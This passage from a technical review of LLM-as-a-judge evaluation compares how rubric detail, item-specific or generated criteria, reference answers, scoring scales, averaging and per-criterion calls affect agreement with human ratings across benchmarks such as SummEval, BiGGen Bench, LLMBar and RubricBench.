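| TheNextChapter | Stories | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.340 | 0.147 |
| ROSCOE | Step-by-step reasoning | 0.294 | 0.349 | 0.392 | 0.098 |
| HANNA | Stories | 0.232 | 0.262 | 0.318 | 0.086 |
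| FLASK | Answers to questions and problems | 0.365 | 0.409 | 0.408 | 0.043 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.345 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.031 |
| InstruSum | Summaries that follow instructions | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.023 |
| OpinSummEval | Summaries of reviews | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.328 | 0.012 |
| Topical-Chat | Dialogue replies | 0.421 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.005 |

The definitions and score descriptions helped on only three datasets, the two collections of stories and the reasoning problems. On the other five, they changed the average by between −0.014 and 0.007. Story criteria include surprise and empathy, which raters could interpret in many ways, and "logicality" could easily mean something other than common sense. A word like "fluency" needs less explanation. On SummEval, the correlation for fluency was 0.310 with the holistic prompt, 0.314 with the name and 0.312 with the full rubric.

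The full rubric also made some results worse. For insightfulness, the criterion's name raised the correlation from 0.327 to 0.444, but the full rubric lowered it to 0.339. For groundedness in dialogue, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation fell from 0.365 with the name to 0.318 with the full rubric, although this rubric is simple.

In Liu and colleagues' G-Eval ablations, adding a task introduction and a definition to a prompt that already named the criterion raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation on SummEval by 0.055. In Murugadoss and colleagues' study, the full rubric gained only 0.007 over the criterion's name alone. The two studies used different measures and judges. Murugadoss and colleagues also averaged 20 answers for every prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues do not say whether they did the same for their shorter prompt. The smaller gain in Murugadoss and colleagues' study makes it more likely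 that averaging produced part of the 0.055.

### Perplexity as a rival to prompting

Murugadoss and colleagues also tried scoring texts without a prompt. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the task and the earlier tokens. If every token had a probability of one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. More predictable texts have lower perplexity, so the researchers presumably reversed its sign to get positive correlations. GPTScore uses the same probabilities but puts the criterion in an instruction first. Perplexity alone produces one number per text, whichever criterion people rated, so the fairest comparison is with the holistic prompt.

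On SummEval, perplexity averaged 0.408, higher than any of the three prompts. This comparison covers different judges, because the GPT models have no perplexity scores. Four open models have results for perplexity and all three prompts, and their averages over all the criteria are:

| Method | Mean correlation, four open models |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.299 |
| Holistic prompt | 0.285 |
| Criterion name | 0.317 |
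| Full rubric | 0.341 |

Perplexity was slightly better than the holistic prompt and worse than the prompts with a criterion. The exceptions were Mistral, with 0.324 for perplexity and 0.311 for the full rubric, and Prometheus-2, a model trained for judging, with 0.333 for perplexity and 0.266 for the full rubric. Murugadoss and colleagues left out Prometheus-2's very poor results for the shorter prompts.

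Perplexity did best on surface qualities of the text. Its correlation was 0.430 for fluency in SummEval, compared with about 0.31 for every prompt, and 0.731 for readability, compared with at most 0.341 for the prompts. It was almost useless for groundedness in dialogue, where the four open models had correlations between 0.007 and 0.108, because a reply can be predictable English without using the supplied fact.

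Perplexity's highest correlation with human ratings, 1.000 for harmlessness on FLASK, is suspect. Murugadoss and colleagues attribute it to training that makes models avoid harmful text, but it is more likely that very few texts had a harmlessness rating. With two texts, Pearson's r is always 1 or −1 unless the scores tie. This result also raises perplexity's average for the group of criteria that includes fluency and readability to 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompting.

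The low temperature may also have worsened the prompted judges' results, as it did ChatGPT's with the score-only form in Chiang and Lee's experiment. Perplexity doesn't have this problem because it varies continuously.

### Taking an item-specific rubric apart

Yamauchi and colleagues used BiGGen Bench, in which every item (a single request to a model) has its own rubric. In *The BiGGen Bench*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it. Eighteen of them wrote items for abilities such as planning, reasoning and using tools, and gave each item a reference answer, a criterion and a description of every score from 1 to 5. Native speakers of ten languages wrote more items. GPT-4 then drafted about as many again, using these as examples, and the researchers checked the drafts and revised or removed poor ones. The final set has 765 items across 77 tasks.

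The criteria are specific. For one mathematics problem, the criterion is whether the solution substitutes variables several times to reduce the number 560. For a question about what a character will do next, it is whether the response predicts that Emma will use Max's past experience to persuade him not to break a castle. *SPRI* (2025) reports that the human raters scored responses with the same rubrics.

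The judges in Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which graded responses from three older models. They wrote feedback before each score, and the researchers averaged five scores per response. These are the correlations with human scores:

| Prompt contains | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and a reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
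| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Removing the criteria lowered performance more than removing the reference answer did. Removing both lowered GPT-4o's performance by 0.179, well over the 0.103 sum of the two separate losses. A reference answer can partly replace the criteria, since a judge can work out from a good answer what a response should contain. The criteria therefore improved GPT-4o's performance by 0.075 when it had a reference answer and by 0.151 when it did not. For Llama, the gains were 0.086 and 0.235.

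The prompt without criteria, which Yamauchi and colleagues took from MT-Bench, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors in a single score, so it is not quite holistic. GPT-4o did much worse with this list of six general qualities than with one description of what the particular response needed to do.

GPT-4o's scores were about as consistent without the criteria as with them, but they agreed less with people's. Krippendorff's alpha between its five scores was 0.908 with the full prompt and 0.909 without the criteria. A judge can consistently apply the wrong standard, so a team cannot tell from repeated scores alone whether its criteria are good.

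Averaging the five scores worked better than taking one greedy answer, which the judge produces by always choosing its most likely next token. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.635 for the greedy score, 0.647 for the most common of the five scores and 0.666 for their mean. More than half of the gain came from keeping the mean's fractions, as expected from the argument for averages in the previous section. The total gain of 0.031 is slightly larger than the gain from adding the reference answer to a prompt with criteria. With neither criteria nor a reference answer, averaging raised Llama's correlation from 0.273 to 0.346 but GPT-4o's only from 0.466 to 0.487.

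Written feedback raised GPT-4o's agreement with people only when the prompt lacked criteria, but it can also make scores more repeatable. Yamauchi and colleagues also used EvalBiasBench, which pairs correct answers with flawed ones designed to exploit judges' biases. When GPT-4o had criteria but no reference answer, its consistency (alpha) was 0.647 when it scored directly and 0.869 when it wrote feedback first. This experiment measured only consistency, so the scores may not have become more accurate.

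### Why the two experiments differ

In Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment, the closest match to Murugadoss and colleagues' conditions is GPT-4o scoring directly, without a reference answer. Adding criteria raised its correlation from 0.422 to 0.641, a gain of 0.219. In Murugadoss and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo gained 0.055 between the holistic prompt and the full rubric. Reference answers cannot explain the difference. Only Yamauchi and colleagues supplied them, and they reduce the gain from criteria, so excluding them makes the disagreement larger.

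The judge's strength explains some of the variation within each experiment. Llama 3 8B gained more from the full rubric than GPT-4 Turbo did, and Llama 3.1 70B lost more than GPT-4o when the criteria were removed. But GPT-4o, a strong judge, still lost a great deal, so strength cannot explain why the two experiments differ.

The most likely reason is that some criteria are more familiar to the model than others. Its training data includes many discussions of fluency and coherence, so its standard for them is probably close to the raters'. But it has no way to infer that raters will look for repeated substitution in one answer and a remark about Max's past in another. The gains fit this explanation: almost nothing on Topical-Chat and 0.031 on SummEval, compared with 0.147 for one set of story criteria and 0.219 on BiGGen Bench. This is an inference from separate experiments, since nobody has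 used the same judge to test both familiar and item-specific criteria while adding a name, a definition and score descriptions one at a time.

Kim, Suk and colleagues compared two judges' scores with the same human ratings under three kinds of criteria: MT-Bench's general list, FLASK's criteria for broad skills, and rubrics written for each item. Both judges' scores correlated most strongly with the human ratings when they used the item-specific rubrics. Prometheus-2-BGB, an open model, had a higher correlation with these rubrics than GPT-4 Turbo had with the general list.

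More surprisingly, the more detailed FLASK criteria did worse than the general list. Kim, Suk and colleagues suggest that this is because the FLASK criteria were chosen first and then matched to suitable questions, while the BiGGen Bench items came before their criteria. If so, a criterion's fit to the item matters more than its detail, and extra detail about the wrong quality can do harm. Chiang and Lee reached a similar conclusion about G-Eval's mismatched fluency prompt.

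The way researchers calculate the correlation may also exaggerate the value of item-specific criteria. Yamauchi and colleagues had only three responses per item, so they must have pooled scores from different items. Suppose people score two responses 4 and 5 under a lenient rubric, and two responses to another item 1 and 2 under a strict one. A judge without the rubrics gives each pair 3 and 4. It orders both pairs correctly, but Pearson's r over the four responses is only 0.32. A judge that reads the rubrics can tell which one is strict. Part of the gain on BiGGen Bench may therefore come from matching the level of scores on each item, which is of little use to someone who only wants to know which of two responses is better.

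In both experiments, as in G-Eval, the judge also received the standard that the human raters had used, so a rubric written without consulting the raters may help less. When the criteria are familiar, changing the prompt also seems to improve newer judges little. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that the original SummEval guidelines, a rewritten version and G-Eval's prompts led to almost the same agreement with the experts.

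Essay grading falls between these cases, because a detailed rubric can cover many essays on one question. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), replacing such a rubric with a generic one lowered Llama 4's overall agreement with human graders on one question from 0.638 to 0.561, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two human graders reached 0.620, so the judge fell from slightly above the human level to clearly below it.

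### How many scores need a description

Writing five descriptions for every criterion takes time, and most of them may be unnecessary. Yamauchi and colleagues removed some of the score descriptions from the BiGGen Bench rubrics while keeping the general statement of each criterion. The correlation was highest when they described only scores 1 and 5, but barely higher than with all five. Given descriptions of the worst and best responses, a judge can apparently place the others between them. A team could therefore start by describing the two ends of the scale and add a description for a middle score only if the judge's scores differ from the raters' there.

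The descriptions may also affect judges' scores less than rubric writers assume. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the rubrics' scales so that 1 stood for the best text and 5 for the worst, and left the descriptions otherwise unchanged. They converted each reversed score s to 6 − s and counted how often it matched the judge's original score. Because judges do not always repeat their own scores, the researchers also ran the original rubric twice and subtracted the share of matches after reversal from the share of matches between those two runs.

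On SummEval, GPT-4o mini repeated its score 90 per cent of the time, but only 65 per cent of the time after the reversal, a shortfall of 25 points. The shortfall was 17 points for Gemma 4 31B and 4 for GPT-5.4. On BiGGen Bench, which uses item-specific rubrics, it was 24 points for GPT-4o mini and less than 1 for GPT-5 mini. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, 34 of 35 cases showed some shortfall.

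An upside-down scale is unusual, and people would make mistakes with it too. But the result suggests that some judges give high numbers to texts they judge to be good, without fully checking the rubric's definition of each number. This tendency does no harm on an ordinary scale, and it may partly explain why the middle descriptions add so little there. It is a reason to avoid scales on which a high number means something bad, such as an error-severity score, unless a team has tested its judge on them.

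Scored examples are another way to show a judge what a score means. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, gave judges background on the task and three essays on the same question, with high, medium and low human scores. The judges graded 13 combinations of essay question and criterion. Adding the examples and background raised GPT-4o's Kendall's τ on all 13, by 0.052 on average, but raised Llama 3.1 70B's on only five. On the first essay question, for instance, GPT-4o rose from 0.452 to 0.554 for word choice, while Llama fell from 0.547 to 0.507. Llama had started well ahead there, so it may have had less to gain from the examples.

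The examples did little when they came from a different task. Huynh and colleagues also had the judges answer yes/no questions about whether a response followed its instructions, and gave them examples that answered other questions about other instructions. GPT-4o's τ rose from 0.464 to 0.471, and Llama's fell from 0.445 to 0.426. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) used much shorter examples, a few words in brackets within each criterion, and found that they brought judges' grades closer to people's. Unlike the examples from other instructions, these always concern the response that the judge is grading.

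## Criteria that the judge writes for each task

People had to write or check a rubric for every item in BiGGen Bench, which is impractical for a chatbot that receives thousands of different requests. The judge can instead write new criteria for each instruction before it grades any response, whereas G-Eval reuses one list of steps.

### LLMBar

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested this approach on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses. In each pair, only one response follows the instruction. Of these pairs, 100 are ordinary ones from existing preference datasets, and the researchers edited or dropped any where choosing the better response was a matter of taste.

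In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong response tends to look better. For 134 of these, the researchers found two similar instructions and paired a weak model's response to one with a more polished response to the other. For example, one instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right response is just "96", while the wrong one explains the general formula and never gives the number. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction, and for 47 it wrote a response that only seems helpful. The researchers made the last 46 by hand. They discarded candidates that ChatGPT judges mostly got right, so ChatGPT was bound to do badly on the rest. In a sample, two experts agreed on 18 of 20 ordinary pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones.

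The plain prompt asks which response is better and allows no explanation. Zeng and colleagues tried several additions:

- **Fixed rules.** The judge should put precise execution of the instruction first, and a response should contain no more and no less than the instruction asks for.
- **Written reasoning.** The judge explains its evaluation briefly before choosing.
- **Its own criteria.** The judge reads only the instruction and writes up to three questions about it. For "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4 asked whether the response has exactly three tips, whether they are relevant and beneficial, and whether it leaves out other advice.
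- **Its own reference answer.** The judge responds to the instruction itself, then compares the two responses with its own.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders. These are GPT-4's accuracies, in per cent:

| Prompt | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5 | 73.1 |
| Rules | 95.5 | 80.8 |
| Rules and written reasoning | 94.5 | 76.6 |
| Rules and own criteria | 93.0 | 82.0 |
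| Rules and own reference answer | 95.5 | 82.6 |
| Rules, own criteria and own reference answer | 96.0 | 82.8 |

On the adversarial pairs, the rules account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points between the plain prompt and the best one. They also take the least work to add, since the same few sentences serve every pair. But they might help less on other data, because they closely match how the researchers built these pairs: a response to a similar instruction rarely contains exactly what the original asked for.

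Adding the judge's own criteria to the rules raised average accuracy by only 1.2 points when the four adversarial groups were weighted equally despite their different sizes. When every pair was weighted equally, accuracy rose from 81.0 to 83.4 per cent. The criteria helped most on the 134 pairs built from similar instructions, where accuracy rose from 78.7 to 83.2 per cent. On the 47 pairs where GPT-4 had written a deceptively unhelpful response, accuracy fell from 77.7 to 73.4 per cent. The drop is only four judgments out of 94, but it makes sense. Asking a question about the instruction can reveal that a response answers a different instruction, but a response designed to seem correct may still pass.

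Written reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with the rules alone. Zeng and colleagues observed that the reasoning often favoured the more polished response even more strongly.

ChatGPT gained more from writing criteria than GPT-4 did. Its accuracy on the adversarial pairs rose from 30.6 per cent with the rules alone to 37.3 per cent with the criteria added, which is still worse than guessing.

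The researchers also tested GPT-4 on two-digit sums in base 9. It picked the right answer 21.3 per cent of the time when given the rules, and 93.5 per cent when it also used its own criteria and reference answer. The reference answer probably caused the improvement, because writing it required GPT-4 to work out the sum. On instructions that restricted wording, the same additions raised accuracy only from 46.6 to 55.6 per cent.

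### How a generated list can miss the point

Suppose someone writes, "My guests arrive in 15 minutes. What starter can I make?" Response A suggests sliced tomatoes and mozzarella with basil and oil. Response B is a neatly formatted recipe for onion tartlets that take 40 minutes to bake.

| Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a starter that suits guests | Yes | Yes |
| Lists ingredients with quantities | No | Yes |
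| Has numbered steps | No | Yes |
| Includes a serving suggestion | No | Yes |
| Can be ready in 15 minutes | Yes | No |

A judge might write all of these criteria except the time limit. B would then win by four to one, although it is useless to the person who asked. If the judge added the time limit, B would still win by four to two. The judge therefore has to identify the decisive criterion as decisive, as well as list it.

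### Criteria that made GPT-4o worse

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B write yes/no criteria for each request and then judge by them. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and about 10,200 pairs from PPE, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot responses. The judge checked each response against one criterion at a time, and the response with the higher total won. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

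| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Split and filtered, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

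Criteria written from the request alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all four cases. Shen and colleagues blame the drop on criteria that are too general, overlap, leave out important qualities or reward the wrong response.

The grading procedure probably made this worse. The judge saw only a response and a criterion, without the original question, and was not allowed to use outside knowledge. The instructions for writing criteria also ruled out answering the question directly. In a law example from the paper, an early criterion is whether the response "correctly considers the legal elements" of malicious prosecution, but it doesn't name those elements, so a judge that follows its instructions can't check this. Without criteria, GPT-4o could use what it knew about the law.

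Ties may explain why accuracy fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scoring rule picks no winner when two responses have the same total. Equal totals are likely when the criteria are general and the same model wrote both responses, as GPT-4o did for these JudgeBench pairs. If ties counted as errors, a judge that tied 30 per cent of pairs and got 61 per cent of the rest right would have an accuracy of about 43 per cent.

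### What repaired the criteria

The largest improvement on JudgeBench, 23.9 points of accuracy, came from showing GPT-4o four sample responses of its own and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro before it wrote the criteria. On PPE, however, GPT-4o still did slightly worse with these criteria than with none.

Next, the researchers had the model split any criterion that more than two of the sample responses met, since it did little to distinguish the responses. They removed criteria that overlapped with others or favoured a weak model's responses over a strong model's. The process stopped after 15 rejected proposals, when the average list had grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Finally, they gave less weight to criteria whose verdicts tended to agree with one another.

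The reason for the weighting is clearest in a simplified case. Let μ be a criterion's edge, meaning how far its verdicts lean towards the better response on average. If m criteria have equal weight, the same edge, noise with variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between their errors, then

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−(μ² / 2σ²) × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ])

The last fraction is the effective number of independent criteria. With ρ = 0.3, seven criteria are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, 20 are equivalent to 3.0, and no list can exceed 3.3. A longer list therefore helps little if its criteria tend to give wrong results on the same comparisons. Criteria that favour the worse response have a negative edge and offset good ones, so the researchers tried to remove them.

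Much of the gain on JudgeBench depended on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full method reached 73.3 per cent with samples from both Gemini and GPT-4o, 72.4 per cent with Gemini's alone and 62.3 per cent with GPT-4o's alone. The criteria may have passed parts of Gemini's answers to the judge. Shen and colleagues did not test a judge that saw the same eight responses without criteria, so it is unclear how much turning the responses into criteria helped.

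Splitting criteria can also make a list worse. One PPE request is for a sales email that is as short as possible and focuses on how much money the service makes for the customer. The initial seven criteria include a 100-word limit and a ban on irrelevant technical detail. Only one of the final 30 concerns brevity, while others reward an analogy, a case study, statistics and a description of the technology, so an email that met most of them would be unlikely to be short.

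### Generated and human-written criteria compared

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared the two kinds of criteria on 1,147 pairs of responses. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria from each instruction, without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most lists have four to six criteria. These are the judges' accuracies, in per cent:

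| Judge | No criteria | Own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The judges could apply good criteria but had trouble writing them. They did 22 to 28 points better with criteria written by people than with their own, and the gap was nearly as large for strong judges as for GPT-4o-mini.

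Criteria written from the instruction alone helped every judge, unlike in Shen and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues favoured pairs whose rejected response was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident in tone. A judge without criteria often prefers such a response, so even a mediocre list can help by focusing the judge on the task. Judges without criteria would probably do better on ordinary pairs than on these, and human criteria would probably help less.

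Generating more criteria did not make up for their poor quality. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent when the researchers increased the number of sampled lists from 4 to 32, and two rounds of refinement lowered it from 46.7 to 45.7 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 per cent with two human criteria per pair. Across five ways of generating lists, 54 to 76 per cent of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human lists, and the generated lists omitted about half or more of the human criteria.

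In one task, the user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. Under the human-written criteria, the response should point out the missing rate and ask for it. The judge's own criteria cover the calculation instead, so the judge picked a response that assumed 3 per cent over one that asked for the rate.

Criteria written by humans do not prevent every mistake. In one case, the judge noted that a response lacked the complete code that the criteria required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as binding, which would also settle the choice of starter.

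Generated criteria can also do worse than a general instruction written by people. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges that used the human raters' original instructions with judges that wrote three weighted criteria per request. With Qwen3-32B, writing criteria lowered Kendall's τ from 0.294 to 0.042 for simplified sentences and from 0.334 to 0.260 for chatbot helpfulness. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised τ from 0.069 to 0.152 for predicting which code suggestions programmers accepted. The raters' instructions may have been less useful there because the programmers were only deciding whether to use the code.

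### Lists that fail good responses

An irrelevant criterion may do no harm in a comparison if neither response meets it, but it does more damage when a response has to reach a pass mark. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges passed 95.8 to 100 per cent of correct reports when they used a hand-written checklist, but at most 4.2 per cent when they used a generated one. Nearly all the generated checks that correct reports failed were for something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Without a checklist, every judge passed every correct report, but Claude Sonnet also passed every report that had left out a finding.

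Examples from similar requests can make generated criteria more specific. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B write criteria for health questions and compared the resulting scores with those from physicians' criteria. The Spearman correlation was 0.426 when the model saw only the question, 0.466 when it also saw physicians' criteria for random questions, and 0.545 when it instead saw physicians' criteria for similar questions.

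Some of the weakness at the low end may come from criteria with the wrong sign. In one example, a woman is in labour at a rural health post that cannot perform surgery. Qwen's list, written from the question alone, has ten criteria, and the judge adds up the points for every criterion that a response meets. Five of the criteria describe good behaviour but have negative points. For example, a response loses four points if it meets "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so a response that does everything right scores zero. Over 300 questions, the average score was −0.035 with lists written this way and 0.366 with the physicians' lists.

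Before using a generated list, a team can catch irrelevant checks and reversed signs by scoring a few responses it already knows are good.

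## Scoring one criterion per call or several at once

A team can ask the judge to score all the criteria in one call or make a separate call for each, as G-Eval does. Separate calls cost more, but they are worth the money if their scores agree more closely with human scores or if each score adds information that the others lack.

### Four scores in one answer

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score SummEval summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output, in that order. GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human ratings. This means that GPT-4's coherence scores account for 96 per cent of the variation in its consistency scores, compared with 10 per cent for people. But a summary that reads well and names the wrong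 footballer as the substitute should score high for coherence and low for consistency.

The likely cause is that GPT-4 writes its scores one after another. When it reaches the consistency score, its input contains the article, the summary and its own coherence score. In reviews and school reports, good marks often appear beside other good marks, so a model trained on such text will probably tend to give a second score close to the first. Stureborg and colleagues call this anchoring, after people's tendency to keep their estimates near a number they have just seen.

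A simple model shows how strong the pull would have to be. Suppose the second score is a blend, with weight w on the first score and weight 1 − w on the score that the judge would have given in a separate call. If the two separate scores would have had equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the printed scores have the correlation

r = [w + (1 − w)ρ] / √[w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ]

If ρ is 0.315, as it is for people, w must be about 0.81 for r to reach 0.979. But GPT-4 might mix up the two criteria even in separate calls. If the correlation between its separate scores were ρ = 0.8, w would be about 0.68. We can't tell which value of w is right from the comparison with people, because it doesn't include GPT-4's scores from separate calls.

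A second experiment better isolates the effect of earlier scores. GPT-3.5 again scored all four criteria in one output, but the researchers varied where coherence came in the order. Kendall's τ between its coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. The loss of about 0.04 is small given the correlation of 0.979, because a score that mostly repeats an earlier one still reflects a summary's general quality, which is correlated with every human rating. The experiment covers only one criterion and one model, with no significance test, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

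### Wider scales and repeated answers

Stureborg and colleagues also wanted fewer ties, so they had GPT-4 score the summaries on several scales. For each scale they took either one answer at temperature 0 or the average of ten answers at temperature 1. These are the values of Kendall's τ, averaged over the four criteria:

| Scale | One score | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.339 | 0.397 |
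| 1 to 5, with "weak" or "strong" added | 0.369 | 0.373 |
| 1 to 5, in steps of a third | 0.413 | 0.392 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.428 | 0.389 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.383 | 0.379 |

Moving from a five-point to a ten-point scale added 0.089 when the judge gave a single answer. With ten answers averaged, the width of the scale made little difference, and the narrowest scale did slightly better than the others. Averaging answers and widening the scale both separate summaries that would otherwise tie, so a team that does one has less to gain from the other.

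Averaging on the 1-to-10 scale may be less harmful than it looks in the table, because part of the drop in τ from 0.428 to 0.389 may come from ties. Consistency, where the experts' scores had the most ties, dropped the most, from 0.433 to 0.366. The other three criteria dropped by between 0.026 and 0.034. The two columns are also harder to compare because they differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers.

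In practice, a hundred-point scale offers fewer than a hundred levels. In 64,000 answers, the GPT models gave scores of 90 and 95 far more often than 92, and they almost never gave scores from 1 to 60.

Later evidence favours a different scale, 0 to 5. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale and 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale. On the 25 items from SummEval, the figures were 0.582, 0.463 and 0.567, so agreement was again lowest on the 0-to-10 scale.

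Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls when two sets of scores differ in level or in order. If people score three texts 2, 3 and 4, a judge that scores each one a point lower has an intraclass correlation of only 0.67. Li and colleagues also allowed fractional scores on every scale, which removes the main advantage of the wider scales. The students changed scales too, and the six men among them agreed with one another less on the ten-point scale (0.836) than on the five-point one (0.904), so the judges may not be the only reason for the ten-point scale's weak result. On MT-Bench, the ten-point scale had the highest correlation, at 0.570 compared with 0.517 for the five-point scale.

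The two studies give some reason to use a 1 to 10 scale if a team takes one whole-number score per text and only wants to rank texts. If the scores need to be at the same level as people's, there is better evidence for a 0 to 5 scale with fractions.

### The recipe and its test on RoSE

Stureborg and colleagues combined their findings into a recipe in which the judge scores one criterion per call, from 1 to 10, at temperature 0 and without reasoning first. The prompt includes the definition and evaluation steps that the human annotators used. They left out reasoning because a single GPT-3.5 score at temperature 0 did better than any average of ten scores that followed reasoning, whatever the temperature.

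The prompt should also include the source document, even for criteria that don't need it. Removing the source article lowered GPT-3.5's τ for fluency from 0.237 to 0.212, although fluency depends only on the summary's own sentences. For relevance, τ fell from 0.330 to 0.183. Surprisingly, it stayed above zero, even though nobody can tell whether a summary includes an article's main points without the article. GPT-3.5 must have based some of its relevance scores on other features of the summary that happened to correlate with relevance.

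The researchers had chosen these settings on SummEval, so they tested the recipe on RoSE, a newer collection of human judgements. RoSE's annotators break content into single facts and record how many of them a summary contains. Its three parts come from CNN/DailyMail (news articles), SAMSum (chat conversations) and XSum (extremely short summaries). The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for the recipe and for their rebuilt versions of two rivals: G-Eval, which uses generated steps and averages ten answers, and Chiang and Lee's rate-then-explain prompt, which has no steps.

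The recipe reached a τ of 0.220 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.308 on SAMSum, significantly better than G-Eval on both. It also scored higher than rate-then-explain on both, but that difference was significant only on CNN/DailyMail, at 90 per cent confidence. On XSum, it was not significantly better than either method. The SummEval articles come from CNN/DailyMail, so the only significant gain over rate-then-explain was on the kind of text the researchers had used to choose their settings.

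The test cannot show which difference helped, since the methods vary in scale, temperature, number of answers and steps. G-Eval was at a further disadvantage because its generated steps more often led GPT-4 Turbo to write text without a final score. Written reasoning does not clearly separate the methods either, because the researchers' published prompt asks for a rationale after the score, much as rate-then-explain does.

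The test also can't show whether separate calls help. RoSE has one human measure per summary, so all three methods scored a single quality. The advice to score one criterion at a time is based on the SummEval experiments, which compared different orders within one output.

### Damaging one quality at a time

Separate calls remove earlier scores from the judge's input, but a judge may still confuse the criteria. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested for this by deliberately damaging texts. They first noticed the problem on SummEval, where GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion sometimes agreed better with human ratings of a different criterion than with ratings of the same one. When the model explained a fluency score, it sometimes discussed other qualities too.

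One of their texts is a summary about Josh, who wants to buy a tablet and plans to call Brian for advice. A damaged version has phrases in an awkward order, such as "Better than Apple are other brands", but keeps every fact. Its fluency score should fall. Its score for informativeness, the closest of their criteria to relevance, should stay the same. For each type of damage p and each criterion c, the researchers calculated the average drop over N texts:

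drop(p, c) = (1/N) × Σ [score of the original on c − score of the damaged text on c]

The researchers used 11 criteria, including overall quality, and 18 types of damage, each aimed at one criterion. GPT-4 wrote the damaged versions of 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. Human annotators then judged a sample to check which criteria each type of damage should affect. With detailed definitions, their judgements matched the researchers' expectations 94.4 per cent of the time.

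These are some of the drops in GPT-3.5's scores. For comparison, the score descriptions in one version of the fluency prompt run from 1 to 5.

| Damage | Fluency | Grammar | Coherence | No contradictions | No unsupported claims | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward word order | 1.30 | 1.48 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
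| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 2.52 |
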